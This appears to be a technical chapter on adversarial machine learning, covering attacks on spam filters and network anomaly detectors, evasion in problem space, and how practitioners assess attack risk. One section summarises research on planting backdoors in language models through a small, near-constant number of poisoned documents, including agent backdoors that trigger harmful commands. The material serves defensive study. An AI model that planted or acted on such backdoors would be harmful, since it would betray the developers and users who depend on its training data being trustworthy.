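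Focused attack messages are about as long as ordinary mail, which makes them harder to spot than dictionary attack messages. They also defeat the group's RONI defence, which rejects training messages that reduce the filter's accuracy, because the message they cause the filter to misclassify has not yet arrived.

### Messages, words and shares

A dictionary attack adds few messages but many words. With 204 attack messages, 2% of the training set, the Aspell attack contains seven times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, so each attack message is as long as about 340 ordinary ones.

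A filter could exclude messages of more than 5,000 tokens from training, which would remove fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the test collection. Nelson points out that the attacker could then split the dictionary across several messages. One copy of the Aspell list would take 20 messages, so making every word appear 100 times would take about 2,000. The attacker's share of the training set would rise from 1% to about 17%, although each word would appear there just as often. A percentage of messages is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort unless the maximum message length is also given.

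For most words in SpamBayes, the effect of an attack depends on the attack messages' share of the training set rather than their number, because the raw score compares two shares. If the training set grows tenfold and legitimate mail keeps the same word frequencies, the attacker needs about ten times as many messages for the same effect. Nelson's results fit this, since attacks on 2,000 and 10,000 training messages did similar damage at equal percentages.

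The exception is a word that never occurs in the clean data, such as the name of a new supplier. Its raw score is 1 after a single attack message, and its smoothed score is 0.995 after 100. These scores are the same whether the filter has trained on ten thousand clean messages or ten million, because none of them contains the word.

### Poisoning language models with a fixed number of documents

Language models train on far more data than any spam filter, much of it from the public web, so it matters whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and trained 72 models from scratch,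 with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard training sets ranged from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model size to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text and continued with the trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

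The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution by clean text. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar.

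They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack reached a success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to their fine-tuning results implies that the number needed grows with the dataset, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of its size.

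Two other groups have found that poisoning during fine-tuning succeeds above a threshold number of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in an AI agent's use of software tools, in 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor reliably, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. So the number needed is nearly constant within one kind of attack but can differ twentyfold between attacks.

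The attack's success also depends on how the developer trains the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Putting all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed erased the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching one of their backdoored models to answer in English, the backdoor almost disappeared.

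The backdoors in the study were also simple. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder one, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command, and put their models through a full course of later training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, and on 1.4% of prompts when 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, was poisoned. These are single runs, and because the training set stayed the same size, the effect of the number of poisoned documents can't be separated from the effect of their share of the data. But the results show that ten times the 250 documents used in the earlier study can achieve very little when the behaviour is harder and the model goes through more training afterwards.

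### When clean data strengthens the attack

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 lists of numbers as the poison. A language model told to answer only in German wrote them in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even output like this, if both models started out identical. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

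The extra training does not explain this, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Using twenty times as much poison without clean data raised the rate of German to at most 4%. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none were poisoned, peaked at 59% when 30% were, and fell back to zero when all were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can attribute the trait to either, and it tends to choose the task. The clean data shows the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

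L = 1 / [1 + c/n(p) + c/(a + q·n(c))]

n(p) and n(c) are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to attribute the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. The model gets the general shape right but misses some details, such as the location of the peak, which it puts at about 50% poisoned data instead of 30%.

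The effect requires clean data that resembles the poison. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists of numbers. The effect also requires enough poisoned examples, about 500 alongside 100,000 clean ones in this experiment. It appeared in other settings too, including a small classifier of handwritten digits, but Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and did not test pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

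### What this means for counting effort as a percentage

Both studies show that a percentage alone can be misleading. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough, whereas 1% of the largest training set would be about 1.5 million documents of the size they used. In the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, poisoning 5% of the examples gives a strength of 0.03 with 1,000 examples in total and 0.76 with 100,000. A developer who tested the same percentage of poison on a small sample of the data could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

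The two results are compatible. When similar clean data is plentiful, the last term in the formula almost vanishes, and the strength depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may usually be the case in pretraining, although nobody has tested this explanation there. The SpamBayes formula supports the same explanation, since a trigger that never occurs in clean text is like a word that never occurs in legitimate mail.

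The poisoned share of the training data still matters when the attacker wants to cause errors on ordinary inputs, because clean data also affects how the learner handles those inputs. This applies to most of the dictionary attack and to Kearns and Li's result, which relates the share of bad examples to the learner's overall error rate. A backdoor can leave that error rate almost unchanged, because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger. Describing the effort an insertion attack takes therefore requires the number of poisoned points, the size allowed for each, and the amount and kind of clean data.

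## Altering many data points slightly: the network traffic case

The detector on the Abilene network records one data point every five minutes, so a training week always has 2,016 points. An attacker can't add more, the way a spammer can add messages to a filter's training data, but can alter as many points as they like by sending extra traffic, called chaff, during those time slices. Each point also includes everyone else's traffic from those five minutes, which the attacker can't remove.

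Huang and colleagues describe this situation with the alteration model, in which the attacker may change any or all of the data points but only by a limited total amount. That total is the measure of effort. If a(t) is the chaff sent during time slice t, and there are T slices, the limit is

a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T) ≤ M, with every a(t) ≥ 0

where M is the attacker's budget. The general model also allows reductions, but an attacker on a network can only add. Counting the altered points, as the insertion model does, would be misleading here. An attacker who sent a trickle of chaff in half the slices would "control" 50% of the data, which sounds hopeless for the defender, even if total traffic rose by only 1%.

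### How the detector works

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed the detector that the Berkeley group later attacked. It looks for sudden changes in a flow, meaning all the traffic that enters the network at one site and leaves at another. In the Berkeley group's data, Abilene had 12 sites and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. The detector uses the traffic volumes on 54 links, which are much easier to measure than the flows themselves. These links are the 15 connections between sites, counted once in each direction, plus one link into the network and one out of it at each site. But a large spike in one flow can be barely visible on a link that carries many flows.

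The detector avoids this problem by looking at all the links together. Each time slice is a point in a space with 54 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each link's average volume and then finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance on networks with more than 40 links. The Berkeley group used the first four, which define the "normal" subspace.

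The detector then splits each new time slice x into two parts:

x − average = n + r

The vector n lies in the normal subspace, and r is the remainder, at right angles to that subspace. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold calculated from the training data. Traffic can therefore vary a great deal along the normal directions without causing an alarm. A direction counts as normal because the training traffic varied a lot along it, even if an attacker caused that variation.

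### An example with two links

Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose volumes vary independently. The variance is 9 on A and 1 on B, and the detector keeps one component. This component points along A, so the remainder is B's deviation from its average. The detector raises an alarm when the squared remainder exceeds 9, which happens when B is more than three units from its average. A flood that adds 10 units to B gives a squared remainder of about 100, so the detector catches it.

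Now suppose the attacker prepares for the flood by adding 8 units of chaff to B in a randomly chosen half of the training slices. The chaff raises B's average by 4 and its variance by 16, to 17. A's variance is only 9, so after retraining the component points along B. The remainder is then A's deviation, which a flood on B does not affect.

In general, adding b units of chaff to a fraction p of the slices raises the average by pb and the variance by p(1 − p)b². The budget limits the increase in the average, but the attack depends on raising the variance, so rare large bursts are more efficient than frequent small ones. Bursts of 40 units in 1% of the slices also add about 16 to the variance but raise the average by only 0.4. In practice, the capacity of the link limits the size of the bursts, and an operator is more likely to notice large ones.

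With four components, the attacker only needs to displace the weakest of them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) derives the best alteration for a given budget, measuring the damage by the largest angle between the original subspace and the altered one. If the learner keeps k components and the data varies in more than k directions, the best attack depends on the budget and on how widely the data spreads along the kth component, which is the weakest direction in the subspace, and the (k+1)th, which is the strongest direction left out. In the two-link example, the standard deviations along these two components are 3 and 1, and the attack turns the subspace by 90 degrees.

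### Why a few very large flows matter

A few "elephant" flows account for most of the traffic on a backbone network, while the many "mouse" flows carry almost no traffic most of the time and occasionally spike. The elephants therefore largely determine the normal subspace, as link A does in the example, and a flood along a mouse flow stands out.

Nelson measured how much the length of the remainder grows for each unit of traffic added to a flow. For 99% of flows, the length typically grew by more than one unit, which is possible because a flow crosses 4.5 links on average. The exceptions were two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay so close to the normal subspace that an attacker could probably have flooded them without poisoning the training data.

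Poisoning raises a mouse flow's variance enough to rival that of the elephant flows. Nelson found that the attacker does best by adding all the chaff to the target flow, rather than to an elephant flow that shares some of its links, even though the elephant flow already has a large influence on the subspace.

### Attackers with different amounts of information

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), named after the more robust detector it proposes, tested how well such attacks work within a single training period. The experiments, detailed in Nelson's dissertation, used two consecutive weeks of Abilene traffic from August 2004, one for training and one for testing. For each of the 144 flows, the researchers added chaff, trained the detector, and simulated a flood on that flow in every time slice of the test week. The evasion rate is the share of these floods that the detector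 missed.

| Attacker | What they know about the traffic | How they add chaff | Evasion rate when chaff raises mean link traffic by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | – | 3.67% |
| Uninformed | Nothing | A fixed amount in randomly chosen slices | Lowest of the three |
| Locally informed | Current volume on the link where the flow enters | More when that link is busier | 28% |
| Globally informed | Volumes on all links, including future ones | By numerical optimisation | 38% |

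The locally informed attacker uses the rule

a(t) = [max(0, x(t) − α)]^θ

where x(t) is the current volume on the entry link, α is typically its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. With θ = 2, a slice three units above the average gets 9 units of chaff, and a slice one unit above gets only 1. The rule exaggerates peaks that are already there.

In the two-link example, suppose B is one unit above its average half the time and one unit below it the other half. To raise B's variance above 9, an attacker who adds chaff to a random half of the slices needs about 5.7 units each time, or an average of 2.8 per slice. Adding chaff only when B is high takes just over 4 units each time, or an average of 2 per slice. This timing helps because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts, which is zero for random chaff and positive for chaff that follows the peaks.

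The globally informed attacker can plan the whole week's chaff in advance and add it anywhere in the network. The optimised plan uses only the target flow, so the improvement from 28% to 38% seems to come from better timing. With 30% chaff, the evasion rate exceeded 90%, although adding that much might well reveal the poisoning. No real attacker could have all this information, and the group included the case to explore the limits of the method. However, 38% is not a proven maximum, because the exact problem was too hard to solve and the group solved a simplified version instead. That version relies on an assumption about the traffic that does not hold in practice.

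The 10% rise is relative to the total traffic on each link, so the flow itself must grow by much more. An average Abilene link carried about 12 flows (144 flows, each crossing an average of 4.5 links, spread over 54 links). Adding 10% to the traffic on its links would therefore more than double a flow of average size, and a mouse flow would have to grow many times over. Anyone who measured the flows directly would probably notice, but the designers chose to measure only links, which helps the attacker.

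Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported similar results from an earlier version of the experiment in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They found that 4% chaff doubled the evasion rate from 4% to 8%, that 10% chaff raised it to 24%, and that keeping more principal components did not protect the detector. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem either, because in the later experiments the detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms was close to that of random guessing once the locally informed attacker's chaff reached 20%.

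The unpoisoned miss rate of 3.67% somewhat understates how often the detector misses floods, because the group chose the two weeks in which it missed the fewest. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that the method was difficult to tune on real networks even without an attacker. The floods were also artificial and all of one size, so the results are better evidence of how much poisoning weakens the detector than of how often a real flood would get through. A more patient attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks, which the group called a "Boiling Frog" attack.

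### Comparing the two models

Picture the training data as a table with a row for each data point and a column for each feature. The insertion model limits how many rows the attacker controls, while the alteration model limits the sum of the changes over the whole table. A method that is robust under one of these limits may not be robust under the other.

The numbers from 1 to 101 have a mean and median of 51. If an attacker replaces the 1 with a million, the mean rises to about 9,952 but the median only to 52. If the attacker can instead change any of the numbers, but by no more than 10 in total, the mean can move by only about 0.1. But the attacker can move the median to 55 by raising 51, 52, 53 and 54 to 55, which uses exactly 10. So whether a learner is robust depends on what the attacker can do.

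An attacker under one model can sometimes imitate an attacker under the other. With a large enough budget, an alteration attacker can turn a few existing rows into anything they want, which is the same as replacing them, though they still can't add rows. Conversely, a few extreme rows can have the same effect as many small changes if the learner depends only on a summary such as the variance. This is why bursts of 40 units in 1% of the slices affect PCA the same way as 8 units in half of them.

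A limit on the total does not by itself keep the changes small. If it were the only limit, the attacker would add the most variance to a link by putting the whole budget into a single time slice. Huang and colleagues justify the alteration model partly by saying that the attacker can't control any one data point arbitrarily, since other people are also using the network. Yet they also write that without further restrictions, such as link capacity, the attacker could have "nearly unlimited control of a single data point". The second statement seems more accurate, because other people's traffic prevents the attacker from lowering a measurement, but only capacity and the need for stealth prevent them from raising it enormously.

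Later work on poisoning has often assumed that the attacker inserts new data points. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines poisoning as the injection of specially crafted points, because an attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data. This reasoning holds for malware collections and spam filters, but not for sensors that many people share. The limits assumed for the attacker can also determine whether an attack looks feasible. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) studies a detector that flags items far from the average of past data. It finds that poisoning works well if the attacker is unconstrained, but that suitable external constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult.

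### Small changes to images

The alteration model resembles a limit that later became standard in research on image classifiers. An attacker typically takes an image x that the classifier labels correctly and submits x + δ instead, where δ is a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm and require it to stay below some limit ε. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes, as the traffic attacker's budget does. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Huang and colleagues had already used distances of this kind to measure how much an attacker must change a data point to evade a trained classifier.

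The choice of norm greatly affects which changes an attacker can make. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 lets the attacker change every value by 8, for a total change of about 1.2 million. Under an ℓ₁ limit equal to that total, the attacker could instead turn a black square almost 40 pixels wide completely white, which anyone would notice. Similarly, for network traffic, an ℓ∞ limit rules out concentrated bursts that a limit on total traffic allows.

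The traffic budget covers a whole training set and reflects the attacker's effort and risk of discovery. By contrast, the image limit usually applies to each image separately, after training, so these attacks are exploratory. It is meant to keep the image showing the same thing, so that the original label remains correct.

Clean-label poisoning combines features of both corruption models and fits neither well. The attacker adds a few training images that are correctly labeled but have subtly altered pixels. In the course notes *Class 11*, Team Gibbon discuss an early example, the 2018 paper *Poison Frogs!* by Shafahi and colleagues. Such images look harmless to people and pass standard data quality checks, according to InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*. Both models overstate what this attacker can do, because the insertion model lets them add any images they like and the alteration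 model lets them change every image in the training set. An accurate model needs to limit both the number of images and the change to each one.

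## Limits that the application sets on an attacker

The insertion and alteration models limit how much data an attacker can influence. The application adds other limits. For example, a spammer can't change every feature of a message and can't decide how the recipient labels it. Huang and colleagues used such limits to work out which attacks were realistic against their two systems.

### Which features the attacker can change

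An attacker may control a feature completely, partly or not at all. A spammer can write anything in the body of a message. They control its arrival time only partly, since they choose when to send it but not how long delivery takes. They have no control over the header lines that mail relays add as they pass the message along, though they can forge lines that seem to come from earlier relays.

How much an attacker can change each feature also matters. With SpamBayes, a spammer can only include or omit each word, so they need many words to do much damage. The traffic detector has far fewer features, but each is a volume of traffic, so an attacker can do a lot of damage by making large changes to a few of them.

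Link capacity and the need for stealth limit how much traffic an attacker can add to the network. Huang and colleagues also assumed that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed until the flood has succeeded won't falsify the volume reports that the detector receives. Link capacity is a property of the network, but the need for stealth depends on what the operator watches and how much risk the attacker accepts. An attacker who needs to succeed only once may not mind if the operator discovers the poisoning a day later.

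### Who assigns the labels

A causative attack on a spam filter also depends on how the user labels the attacker's messages. The owner of a personal filter has no reason to corrupt it, so an attacker who needs a wrong label has to trick them. Huang and colleagues argue that getting people to label spam as legitimate is harder than getting them to label a message that isn't an ordinary advertisement as spam. For the latter, an attacker could scramble a legitimate message and add some spam-like elements. The group therefore ruled out integrity attacks that need spam labeled as legitimate and studied availability attacks instead.

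The SpamBayes formula shows how much deception an integrity attack would take. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "refinance" occurs in 500 of the spam messages and none of the legitimate ones. To lower the word's raw score from 1 to a neutral 0.5, the attacker needs about 556 extra messages that contain the word and that the user labels legitimate. If these messages are advertisements, the user has to mislabel all of them. The dictionary attack doesn't require any labeling mistakes, because its messages really are spam.

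The argument rules out only attacks that need wrong labels. The trick with the watch pitch doesn't need them, because the user correctly labels the harmless first message legitimate. Integrity attacks on a personal filter therefore remain possible in principle, but few people would accept hundreds of such messages from a stranger as legitimate.

Webmail is different because the provider can train a shared filter on reports from all its users, and spammers can open accounts too. A spammer can send advertisements to their own accounts and report them as legitimate. Huang and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that this was happening to Gmail. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein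 gave no figures for how well the attempts worked.

A shared filter trains on far more mail than a personal one, so an attacker needs many more false reports to have the same effect. This makes extra accounts valuable, and Bursztein describes busy black markets in them. The provider can make the attack more expensive by limiting how many training examples each user contributes. An attacker's control over labels therefore depends partly on the system's design.

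Because the traffic detector uses no labels, Huang and colleagues considered both integrity and availability attacks potentially feasible there.

### Outsiders and insiders

The application may also limit an attacker to influencing one class of data. Huang and colleagues assume that outsiders can usually create only harmful items, while an insider might also alter harmless ones. In the "refinance" example, an employee with access to the stored training mail could make the word neutral, without tricking anyone, by adding it to 500 of the 5,000 legitimate messages.

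The distinction between insiders and outsiders is only a rough guide to who can affect harmless data. The sender of the harmless watch message is an outsider, and chaff on a network goes into time slices that consist mostly of other people's harmless traffic. A spammer with a webmail account counts as an insider, but almost anyone can open an account. It is safer to list what a person with a given kind of access could add, change or relabel than to assume that outsiders can't affect harmless data.

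### From a list of features to a working program

An attacker has to submit a real object, such as an email, a program or some network traffic, rather than a list of features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space. The system uses a function φ to turn each object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker may be able to calculate a change δ such that the classifier would pass x + δ, but then has to find a real object with those features.

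There may be no object that has the features an attacker chooses and still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, a program can't send stolen data over the internet if its features include no network functions. With the spam filter SpamBayes, an attacker can almost always write a message that contains a chosen set of words, but the message may be unreadable. This is a problem for a spammer selling watches, who needs people to read the message, but not for the sender of a dictionary attack, who only needs the filter to train on it.

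Pierazzi and colleagues define four constraints on an attack in the problem space:

- Available transformations: the changes the attacker is able to make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do after the changes. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on a set of tests.
- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
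- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes must survive any steps that come before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Suppose a malware detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above 0. A malicious app scores 2.0. The attacker finds a feature common in harmless apps, with a weight of −2.5, and calculates that adding it will lower the score to −0.5. But the app can have this feature only if it contains the corresponding code and everything that code needs to work. These additions introduce other features whose weights total 0.8, so the finished app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it.

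Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write the result as x + δ + η, where η is the side effect. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and an attacker modifying software usually can't predict them. The attacker therefore has to build the app, see how it scores and try further changes.

Two theorems describe when such an attack exists. Some permitted change to the features must fool the classifier, and this is sufficient if the attacker can reproduce every permitted change exactly in a real object. An attacker can do this with images, where each pixel can be set independently, but generally not with software. For software, then, an attack on the features alone doesn't prove that a real attack exists.

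Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on Android malware detectors, using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They automatically copied pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, and only added code so that the malicious functions would still work. The altered apps evaded both a leading detector called DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, which examined the apps' code without running it. Under those conditions, the difficulty of producing a working program gave little protection.

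Research has found that a limit on the total change to the features matters less for software than for images. A large change to an image is visible, but few users look at an app's code.

The constraints can matter more in other applications. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The realistic attacks reduced the detectors' performance by 3 to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. The attacks also required few resources, so even a small effect could be worthwhile for an attacker.

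### What real attackers do

Much research on evasion uses gradients, which show how a classifier's score changes when each feature changes slightly. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can calculate its gradients and use them to change an input so that the model misclassifies it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simpler methods, and that researchers often study a single model when the attacker faces a whole system.

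Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and this is the layer that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt.

To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the most commonly targeted sites. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20).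 Phishers have used such tricks, which don't require computing a model's gradients, for decades.

This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The researchers also selected the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how the phishers made the pages.

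They also searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Even reported cases may be weak evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real system without malice, and in others success would not have given a real attacker anything they wanted.

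Apruzzese and colleagues explain the attackers' behaviour by the effort and resources an attack takes. An attacker who can evade a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to do anything harder. But researchers often measure effort in ways that leave out human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade seven phishing detectors, the winning team sent 320 test queries and the third-placed contestant sent 608, but the winners were two people who finished after 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished after 12. The number of days probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because the winners waited to see how their rivals did.

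Academic papers had paid little attention to these practical questions. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used image data and only 20% experimented on real systems. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers by querying them in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. Few explicitly defined what the attacker knew, could do and wanted, so the reviewers had to infer most of this from the experiments.

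More recent work has repeated the argument about gradients without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical. It argues that attackers can't see the deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't normally query such a system, and that network features constrain each other. Its evidence for the lack of known cases comes from earlier work, not from a new search for incidents.

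### What practitioners fear

Surveys suggest that most practitioners have not made these attacks a priority. In a 2022 survey on defences, the general response was "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about that background), but not significantly with one in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056 for the two questions about it).

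With only 12 people, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little, and the survey could easily miss a real association. The researchers also recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the sample isn't representative and may be out of date. The result is plausible, because people trained in security are used to thinking about opponents, but this survey can't establish it.

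### Scoring how feasible an attack is

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to turn such practical limits into a ranking of risks. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about what that attacker could do. Each answer becomes a score between 0 and 1. The feasibility of an attack is the product of the scores for all the conditions it requires:

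F = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If an attack requires control over inputs, scored 0.8, and feedback from the model, scored 0.5, its feasibility is their product, 0.4. If any required condition scores 0, the risk score is 0. FRAME takes logarithms of these products and rescales them across all the attacks it considers. It then multiplies the result by the attack's success rate in published experiments to get the likelihood of success. The final risk is this likelihood times the impact of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 10. FRAME calculates likelihood separately for digital and physical versions of an attack before combining them.

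One test system scored product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker could submit reviews as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.98, to repeatedly changing a review and watching where it appeared in the list. Slowing the system down and copying the model both scored below 3. The system's owners agreed that integrity attacks were the main danger, because users would soon notice delays.

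In tests on six systems, three experts gave FRAME's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is only modest support, because the experts saw the rankings before judging them, and nobody compared the rankings with attacks that had happened. The success rates come from academic papers, 56% of them about computer vision, so they share the bias towards images that Apruzzese and colleagues criticised.

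The formula has weaknesses too. Because it multiplies the scores, an attack looks less feasible if the designers split one condition into two. Three conditions that each score 0.8 give 0.51, while six give 0.26. Rescaling also gives the easiest attack the top feasibility score even if every attack on the system is very difficult, so the results are more useful for ranking the risks to one system than for comparing systems. The experts suggested adding a question about the number of queries, since an attack that needs many queries is easier to detect.

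### Why assume the worst

Attackers don't need gradients to search systematically, which is one reason to doubt that only crude attacks matter. Bursztein describes underground services that let criminals test malicious files against all the common antivirus programs until they find a version that passes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace a gradient-based search with random changes, keeping the best one at each step. This would probably take more attempts, because the gradient shows which changes are most promising, but it could find the same weakness.

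Attackers also change their methods when the rewards change. Bursztein says that when the price of bitcoin rose above $10,000 in late 2017, many people began trying to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, and thousands watched video tutorials on how to do it. A survey of attacks from the year before would not have shown how common this would become.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge. They argue that testing and defences cost money, so a company can reasonably deal with common attacks first. The two positions are compatible if the defender distinguishes limits that the system enforces from limits that reflect what attackers currently find worthwhile. A spammer still can't rewrite the header lines that the recipient's mail server adds. But the effort of rewriting every sales pitch in neutral language is no longer an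 obstacle, as it was when it protected Paul Graham's filter in 2003.

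## What an attacker knows

Even for a spammer who can write any message, the best choice of words depends on what the filter measures and what mail it has trained on. Huang and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the feature space and the data. Some of these are much easier to keep secret than others.

### The algorithm, the features and the data

The learning algorithm is the hardest part to hide from an attacker. SpamBayes is free software and the traffic detector's designers published it, so in both case studies an attacker could read how the learner works. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume generally that attackers know the algorithm. Even a company that keeps its code private often started from a published method, so an attacker has a short list of methods to try.

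A defender has a better chance of hiding the features, because they may have invented some for the task or used a program to select the most informative ones. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, report that security companies often rely on undisclosed features. For example, an attacker who writes a malicious program can see which system calls it makes, but not the reputation score that an antivirus company gives it. Other features are easy to guess, since many text filters look at single words. An attacker may also approximate a specially selected feature with a simpler one.

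A defender can most realistically keep the data secret, because organisations usually protect their users' data anyway. But an attacker can still learn some of it. A spammer knows which messages they have sent to the filter, an insider may be able to read the rest, and an eavesdropper on a network can watch the traffic while the detector collects it. General facts about the data, such as which words are common in English email, are public. The dictionary attack needed only such facts, although better information made both the spam and the traffic attacks more effective.

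### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who lacks some of this information can train a substitute model, design an attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the real one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) compare such an attacker with one who has perfect knowledge in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. Their checklist covers five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, and feedback such as the labels the classifier gives to test items. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) use the same checklist in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, whose journal version dates from 2014, and write that earlier work had discussed attackers' knowledge only qualitatively.

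The 2011 paper does not list the last two items as separate components. If training is deterministic, the algorithm, features and data determine the parameters, but an attacker might also get the parameters directly by copying the trained model.

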